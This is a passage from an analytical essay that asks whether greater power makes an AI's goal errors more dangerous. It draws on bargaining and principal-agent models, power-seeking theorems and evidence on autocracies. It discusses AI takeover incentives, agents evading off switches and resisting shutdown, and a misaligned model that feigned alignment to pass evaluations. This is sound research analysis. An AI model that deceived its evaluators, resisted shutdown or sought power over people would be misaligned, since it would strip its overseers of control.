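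The arithmetic overstates the case for trade in three ways. First, it gives a side that attacks after years of trading a total of 5,000, which leaves out what that side had already earned. The three-round version in Salib and Goldstein's appendix depends on this omission. Two rounds of cooperation give each side 8, and a third would bring it to 12, while attacking instead would leave the attacker with 10. If the attacker kept its 8 as well, it would have 18 and would attack. Past trade therefore gives no protection, and peace depends on what each side still expects to gain. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that cooperation emerges only if the game has no fixed end.

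They also leave out impatience, saying that including it would generally just mean the two sides needed more trades. But if each trade is worth slightly less than the one before, even an endless series has a limited total value. With a loss of 0.06 per cent per trade, the series is worth exactly 5,000, and with any greater loss, no number of trades can make up for the attack. That limit allows a generous discount of about 20 per cent a year if the two sides trade daily, but less than 1 per cent if they trade monthly. The discount has to cover both impatience and the chance that trade will stop.

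Finally, the winner of a war gets a fixed 5,000, while the traders' wealth can grow without limit. But an AI system that had defeated humanity would presumably go on producing things. It would have to compare what people add to its production with what they use up.

Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to argue that people would add something. They describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She hires an accountant for $300 because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. In the same way, an AI system whose goal is to discover prime numbers, and which is short of computer chips, might pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the work better. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that a system short of energy would have a strong incentive to take the world's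 power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a more powerful system might end the shortage by building fusion reactors.

Comparative advantage shows that both sides gain more from trading than from leaving each other alone, but not that the stronger side gains more from trading than from taking what the weaker side owns. Salib and Goldstein cite encouraging evidence on this point, but it comes from people and states. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of states also associate trade with peace. However, these parties could usually hurt each other or were under the authority of a state.

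One of Salib and Goldstein's historical examples suggests that being useful to a stronger party is not enough to protect a weaker one. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants whom it suspected of being secret Jews and took all their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because the Inquisition might imprison a debtor before he repaid them. The victims were valuable to the country, but the Inquisition could use their money to find more victims. Salib and Goldstein use the example to show why AI systems would need protection from people, but it applies equally well to people who depend on stronger AI systems.

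### When one side no longer needs the other

Courts can enforce these rights only while the law's supporters are stronger than anyone who breaks it, as Hart argued of law in general. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that their remedy fails against a high-power system, and that it does little good if people lose their comparative advantage.

They argue, however, that a system would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. It would need to be almost certain to win, with almost no losses, before people could destroy the resources it wanted. People could keep its expected losses high with an off switch that worked only some of the time, or with a device that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Most human computing doesn't need such chips, so using the device could hurt the system much more than it hurt people. The bargaining model supports the idea,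 since the range of possible deals widens as the expected losses from fighting grow. But the threat works only if the system can't disable the device first, and people would have to be very careful not to set it off by mistake.

At that stage, people's safety would depend on how useful they were and how much damage they could still do, and the legal rights would add little to either. This is close to Bengio's view of deals. Salib and Goldstein disagree with him mainly about how powerful a system must be before deals stop working.

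The rights might also help a system reach that level. It could use its earnings to buy computing power, weapons or political influence, and people might lose whatever chance they first had of defeating it. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They would also require systems to report how they use computing power, and would base penalties on how much a breach helped the system gain power. They point out that fines can deter a system with property because it has something to lose. But collecting the fines again requires a state that is stronger than the system.

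In their model, conflict is practically certain without rights, so at worst the rights delay it. In the two-period example, though, delay hurts A, the side that is losing strength. A gets 1.4 by fighting early and at most 1.2 by waiting. If trade added 0.15 to the prize in each period and A could keep the gain, peace would be worth up to 1.5 and A would have no reason to fight. But if A expects B to have no use for it in the second period, A expects to gain from trade only once, so peace is worth at most 1.35 and A fights in the first period.

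Even if the remedy works, people give up some control. Once they have granted a system the right to sue anyone who destroys it, they can't simply switch it off when they dislike what it does. They would have to rely on fines, bans and the prospect of further trade, as they do with corporations.

### Known strengths, united sides and stable goals

The bargaining example assumes that both sides know how likely each is to win, now and later, which is rarely true even for states. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The model can show when no deal is available, but it is a poor guide to when a fight will start.

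People know even less about their chances in a conflict with an AI system, because there are no past ones to learn from. Tests of a system's abilities help only if the system doesn't hold back. Salib and Goldstein mention an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately produced a misaligned version of the model Claude, which wrote that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed its evaluations. Such uncertainty can cause a fight that both sides would have avoided if they had known their real chances. It can also delay a fight if people don't notice that the balance of power is shifting.

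The models also treat each side as a single player, which fits people badly. A company that switches off a profitable system bears the loss alone, while a rival can carry on, so the human side may fail to act early even when that would be best for people as a whole. The human side may also be unable to keep a promise, because one government cannot bind the next. Salib and Goldstein think the assumption may fit AI systems better, since copies with identical goals that could coordinate would act as a single decision-maker. If they are right, a divided human side would be bargaining with a united AI side. If AI systems with different goals took different sides, it would be hard to define either side's strength.

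The bargaining model assumes that each side has the same goals in the second period as in the first, which may be its least realistic assumption. People can change an AI system's goals by retraining it, which Salib and Goldstein count as an attack, and the retrained version may not keep promises the earlier one made. Human goals can change too, for example if people become attached to the systems they deal with and no longer want to switch them off. Retraining could also remove the conflict if it brought a system's goals close enough to people's.

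## Whether a more powerful agent costs its principal more

In the bargaining models, two sides with separate goals either reach an agreement or fight. Most AI systems, however, work for somebody, and economists have studied that arrangement extensively. They call it a principal-agent problem when the agent wants something a little different from the principal, who can't fully observe the agent's work. Researchers in other fields have applied the idea to AI. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, counts it among the robust frameworks for addressing the risks of AI agents, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) recommends it for studying AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals.

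The economist Robin Hanson knew of no result in this literature showing that a given difference in goals harms the principal more as the agent becomes more able, though we might expect one if Bengio's second premise is right. Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) replied to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a slow catastrophe. In his scenario, machine learning makes easily measured goals ever easier to pursue, so corporations keep up their profits by manipulating consumers, police forces reduce complaints by creating a false sense of security, and people gradually lose any real influence over where society is going.

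Hanson distinguishes two ways a principal can lose by using an agent. The agent can earn "agency rents", extra rewards it gets because the principal can't see everything it knows and does. The principal may also get less of what they wanted. Hanson finds it plausible that both losses grow roughly in proportion to the work, so that people who get twice as much value from their agents also lose about twice as much. He reads Christiano's view as requiring losses to grow so much faster than gains that people end up far worse off than before, and he had seen no support for that in the literature.

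### The landowner and the steward

A small example shows why economists' models don't usually produce a disaster. Suppose a landowner hires a steward for a project that is worth 100 if it succeeds. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the steward works hard and 0.4 if he doesn't, and hard work costs him the equivalent of 4. The landowner can't see how hard he works, so she pays him only for success. Working hard raises his chance of being paid by 0.4, so the payment must be at least 10 to make the effort worthwhile. He then earns 8 on average, and the 4 left after subtracting the cost of his effort is his rent. The landowner keeps 72 on average, and would have kept 76 if she could have watched him.

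If the project is worth 200 and the effort costs 8, the rent is 8, as Hanson's rule of proportion suggests. A more capable steward benefits the landowner. For a project worth 100 with effort costing 4, if the steward's hard work succeeds with probability 0.9, a payment of 8 is enough, the landowner keeps 82.8 and the rent falls to 3.2.

Hanson also points out that economists typically assume perfectly rational agents, who are in a sense infinitely smart, and still find modest losses. But the steward in the example can only work or shirk, so greater intelligence would help him little, and the landowner knows both options. Many worries about AI concern an action that the principal never thought of. An economist could easily write a model in which the landowner pays for a result without realising that one way of getting it would ruin her, and the steward picks that way. Economists have had little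 reason to write such a model, since the ruin follows directly from the assumption. The lack of such results in the literature is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small.

The standard models also assume that a court will enforce the contract. Suppose the steward can steal the 100 when the project succeeds. If a court would make him return it with probability 0.9, he expects to keep 10 by stealing, so the original payment of 10 is still just enough to keep him honest. If the probability is 0.5, the landowner must pay him 50. If there is no court, she must pay him all 100, and she gets nothing from the project.

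A landowner in that position would stop hiring stewards, and people might likewise stop using AI systems that they could not hold to any terms. This would limit the damage if the steward could take only the proceeds. But if he could also take the estate, she could lose far more than the project was ever worth, and she might not find out in time. (A steward who expects to become that strong has the commitment problem that states have.)

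In this example, then, a steward's ability makes the project more likely to succeed, but it may also make him harder to catch. Hanson claims that smarter agents have not been found to cause more trouble "all else equal", which leaves out the second effect. His own list of what makes agents troublesome includes hidden information, hidden actions and easy coordination among agents. All three could get worse if the agents were AI systems much more capable than the people employing them.

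Rents also measure only what the agent gains, not how it later uses the money. Hanson accepts that AI systems might save what they earn and eventually own most capital, but he treats this as a separate and familiar concern. The two concerns are hard to separate when the question is control, because small gains can accumulate into power over the principal. A landowner loses little money to a steward who skims a little every year, but the steward could eventually save enough to hire soldiers against him.

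Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage the kingdom, and he doubts that smarter agents would leave the child worse off on average. A possible counterexample is Edward V of England, who was twelve when he inherited the throne in 1483. Within three months his uncle and protector, Richard, had taken it from him. Edward disappeared, and Richard probably had him killed. But one case can't refute a claim about averages, and many adult kings also lost their thrones to their advisers. A fair test would compare how often this happened to child and adult rulers. Richard's advantage also came less from intelligence than from granted power, namely his office and armed men. Hanson may be right that a cleverer minister is usually better for a child ruler, as long as someone else commands the soldiers.

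### What a missing goal costs

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) instead held the error in an agent's goal constant and asked when it becomes harmful. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world but can tell a robot about only some of them. The features compete for limited resources. The robot keeps improving the features it was told about, and the person can change things only through the robot.

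Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value the sum of four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the designers tell the system to pursue only those two. The value to the designers rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly, whichever two features they choose.

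Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this happens much more generally, under two conditions. The first is roughly that any change to the world becomes impossible or undesirable if taken too far, as happens, for example, when people value each further gain in a feature less and less relative to the resources it uses. The second is that at least one feature the goal leaves out can get bad enough. When both conditions hold, any incomplete goal does harm if the robot pursues it for long enough, and the result can be arbitrarily bad if the omitted feature can fall far enough.

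The second condition matters a lot. In the recommendation example, the best possible total is 20, with 5 for each feature. If the system cares equally about the two features it was given and the others can't fall below zero, the total ends at about 14, a loss of 29 per cent. This is bad but not catastrophic. A catastrophe requires that something the designers left out can become much worse than absent, as well-being can when it turns into misery.

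The robot in this model has complete power from the start, and what grows is the amount of optimisation. So the theorem doesn't show what happens when an agent's share of power grows, but a two-feature version of the same trade-off can. As an illustration, suppose that people have 100 units of resources to divide between *x* and *y*, and that they value the result at

√*x* + √*y*.

The best division is 50 for *x* and 50 for *y*. An agent that cares only about *x* then gets control of a share *f* of the resources and spends all of it on *x*. The table shows how much value people lose compared with the best division. In the second column, everyone else keeps splitting what they have evenly. In the third, they respond by shifting their spending to *y*. The last column is for a different agent that spends its share on something people don't want at all.

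| Agent's share *f* | Others split evenly | Others shift to *y* | Agent wants neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 0 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 3.4% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 11% | 68% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 100% |

Within each column, the agent's goal stays the same and only its power changes. If nobody responds, the loss grows faster than the agent's share. At small shares, doubling *f* roughly quadruples the loss. This supports Bengio's second premise, though a weak agent does so little harm that it might go unnoticed.

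If the others do respond, they can undo the agent's effect completely until it controls more than half of all resources. They balance the agent without fighting it, by buying more *y* while it buys *x*. The result is a threshold like the ones that the arguments of Hobbes, Hume and Hart suggest. But the threshold exists only if the others notice what is missing, agree to supply it, and can still buy *y* with their remaining resources. If the agent wants neither *x* nor *y*, the others can't make up the loss by changing what they buy, so people lose something however little the agent controls.

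The table understates Hanson's case in one respect, because it leaves out anything extra that a more powerful agent might produce. If the agent controlled everything but doubled the resources to 200 units, people would get √200, or about 14.1, exactly what they had when they divided 100 units themselves. If resources grew any further, people would be better off than before, even though the agent ignored half of what they cared about. This is true only because more *x* can make up for a lack of *y*. If people needed both, so that they valued the result at √(*xy*), the result under an agent with complete control would be worth nothing to them, however much the agent produced.

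### How close the goals must be

Some writers on AI risk believe that human values are fragile, meaning that a world optimised very hard for one set of values will be nearly worthless by the standards of a set that differs even slightly. On this view, a superhumanly powerful system would need almost exactly the right goals.

The agent in the table is a poor test of this view, because ignoring *y* altogether is a large error. Suppose the agent controls everything and gives *y* some weight, but less than people do. If it gives *y* half the weight people do, they lose 5 per cent. If it gives *y* nine-tenths of that weight, they lose about 0.1 per cent, the same as they would lose to an agent that ignored *y* but controlled only a tenth of the resources. In this example, then, leaving something out is much more dangerous than getting its weight slightly wrong, and goals have to match more closely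 as the agent gets stronger, though they never have to match exactly.

Discussions of fragility often use an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. This goal is very different from ours, so the system's ideal world would unsurprisingly be worthless to us. It is much less clear what to expect from a system that tries to be helpful, honest and harmless but has a slightly odd idea of harmlessness. In everyday situations, it would probably act much like a system with the right idea of harmlessness.

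However, a more powerful system also has more options, and some of them may be unlike anything in its training. With more options, it is more likely that one of them is excellent by the system's own standard of harmlessness but terrible by ours. The example leaves out this danger because the agent in the table can only buy *x* or *y*. The example also assumes that the agent spends everything it has. A system that could almost fully achieve its goals with modest resources would have much less reason to push the world to extremes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for limiting how hard a system optimises. If one of them worked, a system could be very capable without being so sensitive to errors in its goals.

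Fragility could also affect the AI system's own choices. If slightly different values lead to very different worlds, then a world run by people might look nearly worthless to the system, and it would have more to gain from taking over. The size of that gain matters more when an attempt would be risky, since a system that could take over easily might do so even for a small gain. People could reduce the incentive by making sure that a world they controlled still contained much of what the system wanted.

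### Keeping up with a stronger agent

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found ways to avoid the harm without giving the robot a complete goal. One is to make it leave every unnamed feature unchanged, so that any improvement in the named features is a real improvement. Such a robot is hard to build, though, if nobody can list the features it has to leave alone.

In another version of the model, the person inspects the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new goal or switches it off. In the worst case this doesn't help. The robot might wreck something important for a tiny gain before the first inspection, so the person does best to switch it off at once. Inspections do help if the robot wastes nothing and sacrifices features left out of its goal only to gain more of those included. The person can then include whatever they care about most at the moment, let the robot improve it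 for a while, and revise the goal as their priorities change.

This works only if the world doesn't change too much between inspections. If the robot can change the world by at most *ε* per day and the person checks every *δ* days, it can move the world by at most

*ε* × *δ*

before the next check. A robot that works ten times as fast therefore needs checking ten times as often. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not interfere with the person's ability to change its goal. In their model, a person with complete control over the goal can live with a badly incomplete version of it, provided that they are quick enough. Relative power matters here as speed, and as the ability to keep hold of the switch.

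W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, stated a more general requirement in 1956. His law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. In the simplest case, each disturbance requires a different response. If there are twelve kinds of disturbance and the controller has only four responses, it can at best reduce them to three outcomes. It would need twelve responses to get the same outcome every time.

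Chin and colleagues include this law among their conditions for being in control, and they interpret variety broadly. A heating system must be powerful enough to keep a room warm in a blizzard, but a powerful one still fails if its thermostat measures the temperature only once a year. A firefighter needs a hose that reaches the fire. A company that can easily handle one complaint may not be able to handle a thousand on the same day. Chin and colleagues apply the law to what a system will do rather than what it could do. A heater can fail in a blizzard it was strong enough to handle if its owners never let it run at full power.

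The law allows a controller to be weaker than what it controls, as a rider is much weaker than a horse. If turning a system off always produces the same safe result, a single switch can deal with many kinds of misbehaviour, and the person holding it needs neither great strength nor a separate response to each problem. A controller can also reduce the number of disturbances by limiting what the other party can do. Someone who can't follow an AI system's reasoning might still control it by giving it very little access.

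But unlike a blizzard, an agent that resists control looks for weak points. Chin and colleagues describe a commander who has enough troops to defend a position but can't get them to the right place in time, which an enemy can exploit. If an AI system is looking for a way around the switch, the disturbances include anything it can think of, and a less capable overseer may not think of them all. Researchers have to measure how large a capability gap an overseer can handle, because they can't derive it from the law alone.

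Limiting an agent can also make it less useful. Chin and colleagues point out that making one party fit in with another's goals usually narrows what it can do, and that people who solve complex problems need some freedom to do it well. An AI system may be useful because it does things nobody foresaw. Chin and colleagues also observe that a party's goals can change as its options grow, as when people become rich and start to want things they had never considered before. If the same is true of AI systems, giving a system more power could widen the difference between its goals and its principal's, as well as increase the damage it does. The calculations above don't include this effect.

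### Whether an agent would seek more power

In the resource example, the agent has its share *f*, and nothing explains why it would try to get more. Many researchers think it would, whatever its final goal, because power is useful for almost anything. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of this in 2021. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) explains their theorems in detail and argues that they don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

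Turner and colleagues imagine an agent that moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. A discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. They define the power of a state as the reward that the agent can expect to collect from there if it acts as well as possible, averaged over the rewards it might have. In symbols, the power of a state *s* is

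[(1 − *γ*) / *γ*] × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*\*(*s*) is the value of the best course of action starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward in *s* itself, and E is the average over possible rewards. Subtracting *R*(*s*) means that power reflects only what the agent can do next, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit when the agent is very patient.

The theorems compare goals by swapping rewards between states. For example, suppose an agent can move to any one of four states and must then stay there, and one of the four is being switched off. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and being switched off has the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the agent does better by avoiding being switched off. With a hundred states, it does better by avoiding it in 99 per cent of assignments.

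The first theorem is that one state has at least as much power as another under most assignments of rewards if it offers all the other's options, allowing for such relabelling. The second is that, under certain conditions, moving towards the larger set of options is at least as likely to be the best choice as moving towards the smaller one, again under most assignments. A switched-off agent has no options left, so staying on is the better choice under most assignments. Turner and colleagues concluded that such agents would generally stop people from switching them off, "if physically possible". They also conjectured that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

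The condition "if physically possible" makes relative power matter. A weak system and a strong one could have the same reason to avoid being switched off, but only the strong one could act on it. If the theorems describe real systems, a goal that seemed harmless in a weak system could become dangerous as the system gained power, even if the goal stayed the same.

Thorstad doubts that they do. He separates three claims that are easy to run together:

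- Power would help agents to achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue it.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, people would permanently lose power over their own future.

An argument for catastrophe needs the last claim, and Thorstad thinks the theorems come nowhere near proving it. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Power in the theorems also just means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wanted to save the whales or benefit humanity would seek it too. The theorems therefore don't close the gap that Bales found between power-to and power-over. For that step, Turner and colleagues offered only a conjecture about resources.

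For the next objection, Thorstad imagines that designers replace the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. Once the agent enters, it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the second theorem implies that most assignments of rewards favour going there. So either designers could make dangerous agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that its states are all much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

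I find it natural to read the theorems as statements about probability, but

 they only count assignments, and Thorstad's last objection is that such a count reveals little about any real agent. He puts the value of helping an old lady across the street at 1 and the value of robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a villain, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more villainous assignments without making him any more likely to become a villain. In the same way, the chance that an AI system will resist being switched off depends on how its developers train it, which the theorems leave out.

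In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argues that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents, and that at most they show designers need to use some judgement. He also objects that such arguments tend to imagine an agent wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't.

Thorstad's objections to the theorems are persuasive, but his case that training will go well enough is weaker. He accepts that training will leave some errors in a system's goals, but argues that nobody has shown these errors will be large. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea, for example, would be misaligned, but nobody would mind. As evidence that language models understand what people mean, he reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours to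 find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible reasons. But a good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the means and a strong incentive. Thorstad himself distinguishes between understanding a moral reason and being moved by it.

Even if he is right about the theorems, the resource example still holds, because it doesn't assume that the agent wants more power. People could hand over a growing share because the agent was useful, and their loss would still grow. His bank example is a more serious challenge to Bengio's second premise. Someone who wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it is restrained by what he cares about, so making him stronger would not make the bank less safe.

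## Autocracies and the loss of restraint on one person

An autocrat is a ruler whom no election, court or rival party can easily overrule, so a lot depends on his values and judgement. If Bengio's second premise is right, a given flaw in a ruler should do more harm in an autocracy than in a democracy. Comparing the two kinds of country isn't enough to test this, because they also differ in wealth and history, and because an economic crisis often causes a change of leader.

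### Leaders who died in office

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided the problem of crises by studying leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy. Of the 1,108 leaders in their data, which covered 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 77 died in these ways. For 57 of them, Jones and Olken could compare average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after.

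A country's growth changes a good deal anyway, so the study tested whether it changed more than usual when a leader died. Annual growth in these countries has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 6 percentage points, so chance alone would give the difference between two five-year averages a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. Around the leaders' deaths, the variance of that difference (the square of its standard deviation) was 31 per cent greater than chance would produce. If differences between successive leaders explain the excess, a leader one standard deviation better than average raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

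The effect came from autocracies. The same calculation gives 2.1 points a year for 29 autocrats, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The effect was especially clear among nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, and Jones and Olken found no effect among 15 who had them. These groups are small, but we would expect this pattern if parties restrain a ruler.

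But growth did not generally improve when an autocrat died. It rose by 0.4 percentage points on average after the deaths of autocrats and fell by 0.5 points after those of democratic leaders, a difference that could easily be chance. Some successors were better and some were worse. China's income per person grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9 per cent a year afterwards, largely under Deng Xiaoping, who was also an autocrat. Jones and Olken point out that democratic institutions might have prevented Samora Machel's disastrous policies in Mozambique, but might also have obstructed Deng or Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore.

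Power therefore seems to magnify the differences between rulers, for better and for worse. This partly supports the second premise, because a ruler's flaws matter more when nobody can overrule him. But a ruler's quality here includes his competence as well as his aims, and slow growth is much milder than the harms Bengio has in mind. Jones and Olken also found no change in wars after leaders' deaths, though they could have missed an effect because wars are rare.

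Good autocrats are also hard to identify. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant. A country can do well under a mediocre ruler through luck. Bad luck can likewise explain a poor record, although growth figures are hardly the main evidence against the worst rulers.

Another possibility is that autocracies do badly because ruthless people fight hardest to run them, in which case their record is much weaker evidence about the effects of power itself. Hereditary monarchs provide a test because they got the job by birth. *History's Masters* (2020), by Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer, studied European monarchs from the tenth century to the eighteenth. Royal families had married their relatives for generations, which left some heirs less able than others, more or less by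 chance. States did worse under the less able monarchs, but only where no parliament checked them. Ambition can't explain that result. However, the study measured ability, so it shows that restraint limits the damage from incompetence, and restraint might work differently on a cruel heir.

### When one person holds the power

*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) distinguishes personalist autocracies, where one person or a small elite holds power, from institutionalised ones, where a ruling party, a legislature or the structure of the army limits the leader. Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko was personalist, and Mexico under its long-ruling Institutional Revolutionary Party was institutionalised. Between 1961 and 2010, economic growth averaged 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones.

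Blattman and his co-authors then adjusted for lasting differences between countries and for income trends before a regime change. On some measures, a move from democracy to personalist autocracy cut income per person by about 1 per cent in the first year. Institutionalised autocracies never did significantly worse than democracies. But the loss of income under personal rule was significant in only three of the seven main comparisons. The six measures of personal rule also correlate weakly with one another, mostly at around 0.2, and differ on whether Mao's China was personalist. Blattman and his colleagues therefore conclude only that anyone who believes autocracy slows growth should believe it does so mainly where one person or a small elite holds power.

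This result is awkward for the idea that what matters is the ruling group's power over everyone else. Mexico's ruling party was far stronger than any group likely to oppose it. If such regimes still grew about as fast as democracies, the restraint may have come from inside, from senior people who were near enough to equals to block one another. Their subjects benefited from this even though they had little power themselves. (Growth figures reveal nothing, of course, about how these regimes treated their opponents.)

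For that, repression is a better measure. *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2020) used a graded measure of personal rule and found that repression increases as a dictator takes more power for himself. It is difficult to measure the two separately. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* lists the items in a personalism score published in 2021 by the political scientist Joseph Wright, one of Frantz's co-authors. They include personal control of the security forces and high appointments, as well as purges of the army. A ruler who purges his officers therefore scores higher on personal power, and if a measure of repression counted the same purges, the two measures would be partly linked by definition.

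### Famine and mass killing

The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a fairly free press. Newspapers report where people are hungry, and a government that ignores them risks losing the next election. Critics dispute some cases, such as the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, and the claim depends on how many deaths count as a famine and which countries count as democracies.

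Democracies are less good at preventing deaths that happen every year. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen calculated that India's death rate in normal years was enough above China's to cause about as many extra deaths every eight years as China's great famine caused in total. Elections also protect only the people who can vote in them. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed perhaps three million people under British rule, and Bengalis had no vote in Britain.

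The best-known counts of mass killing are by the political scientist R. J. Rummel. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, nearly all of them under authoritarian or totalitarian rule. He concluded that power kills and absolute power kills absolutely. But his totals depend on many judgements. He originally left out the Chinese famine because he thought Mao had not intended the deaths. In 2005 he changed his mind and added 38 million, which roughly doubled his total for Mao's China. Tomislav Dulić checked Rummel's figures for Yugoslavia in 2004 and found them much too high.

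Counting episodes avoids some of these disputes. Barbara Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, examined 126 internal wars and government collapses between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to genocide or political mass murder. She estimated that the risk was about three and a half times as high under autocracies as under democracies. All of these countries were already in crisis, so the difference isn't just that autocracies have more crises, though their crises might be worse.

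### The Great Leap Forward

The famine that Rummel reclassified began with the Great Leap Forward, which Mao launched in 1958 to make China an industrial power within a few years. Officials merged farms into huge communes with shared canteens and sent millions of farmers away from the fields to build dams and smelt steel in small furnaces. Local leaders competed to report record harvests. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, then cut the figure to 250 million. The figure in later official statistics is 200 million.

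The state used these inflated harvest figures to decide how much grain to take from the countryside. In 1959, output fell to about 170 million tonnes, but the state took more than the year before and exported about 4 million tonnes. Output fell again in 1960, to about 144 million tonnes, and deaths peaked. Estimates of the total death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million, partly because records are poor and partly because researchers disagree about how many people would have died in those years anyway.

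The leaders had a chance to stop much of this. Mao had heard about shortages and softened some policies by the summer of 1959, when senior officials met at Lushan. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, described the problems to him in a private letter. Mao had the letter copied for everyone at the meeting, denounced Peng and replaced him. The party then began a campaign against "right opportunists", so officials who admitted that people were hungry risked their careers or worse. The leadership returned to the radical policies and did not seriously reverse them until late 1960.

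Bad aims explain part of what happened. Mao wanted steel and rapid growth, and he gave too little weight to farmers' lives. Historians dispute whether he was willing to let them starve. Frank Dikötter's *Mao's Great Famine* (2010) quotes him as saying in March 1959 that it would be better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Other historians who have read the minutes think he was talking about cancelling half of the country's industrial projects. Either way, there is little sign that he launched the programme to kill anyone.

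Another cause was bad information, which resulted partly from Mao's power. Blattman and colleagues mention the economist Ronald Wintrobe's "dictator's dilemma": people who fear a ruler hide things from him, so he lacks information he needs to survive. But the way the state collected grain also contributed to the famine. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, found that during the famine more people died in areas that produced more food per person, which was not true in other years. They attribute this to the collection system, which took a larger share of the expected harvest from productive areas and could not adjust when the actual harvest was smaller. They also calculated that the countryside had kept enough food overall to avoid a severe famine if people had shared it more evenly.

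Better information would not have been enough. At Lushan, Mao received an accurate warning from one of the most senior people in the country, and he punished the man who gave it. If the others at the meeting had been able to outvote him, they could have saved a large share of the people who died in the following year, without changing his aims. The leaders eventually changed course with Mao still in place. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, told a party conference in 1962 that the disaster was mostly man-made. Mao later purged Liu, who died in custody in 1969.

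The case fits Bengio's argument fairly well. Many politicians want growth too much and dislike criticism, but they do limited damage when colleagues can overrule them. Still, one famine can't show how often unchecked power leads to such results. The same party has continued to rule China without elections since 1962, and there has been no comparable famine.

### The people an autocrat has to keep satisfied

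Even Mao needed officials to collect the grain. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues built a general theory of this dependence in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Their "selectorate" is everyone who could have a say in choosing the leader, and their "winning coalition" is the people whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The coalition might be half the voters in a democracy, or a few hundred officers, officials and businessmen in a dictatorship.

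Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend on keeping his backers loyal. He can give them cash or provide clean water to the whole country, which is worth $50 to each person. If he needs 100 backers, each gets $1 million in cash, so they prefer the cash. If he needs 10 million, each gets only $10, so they prefer the water. Water becomes the better choice once he needs more than 2 million backers. This is true whatever the ruler's character. Even a greedy ruler will provide the water if he needs 10 million backers, while a generous one may lose power by providing it if he needs only 100.

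The size of the selectorate also matters. If the ruler can pick his 100 backers from a million people, a backer who helps a challenger take over has perhaps a one in 10,000 chance of a place in the new coalition. The backer will therefore stay loyal even for much less than $1 million, and the ruler can keep the rest.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. When Blattman and colleagues classified regimes by how many branches of government could veto a policy, they found that personalist autocracies had lower school enrolment and higher child mortality than institutionalised ones, as the theory predicts. When they used a measure of the leader's personal power, the clearer differences were in private investment and productivity. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) reanalysed the original tests and reported that many of the results did not hold once they controlled properly for democracy.

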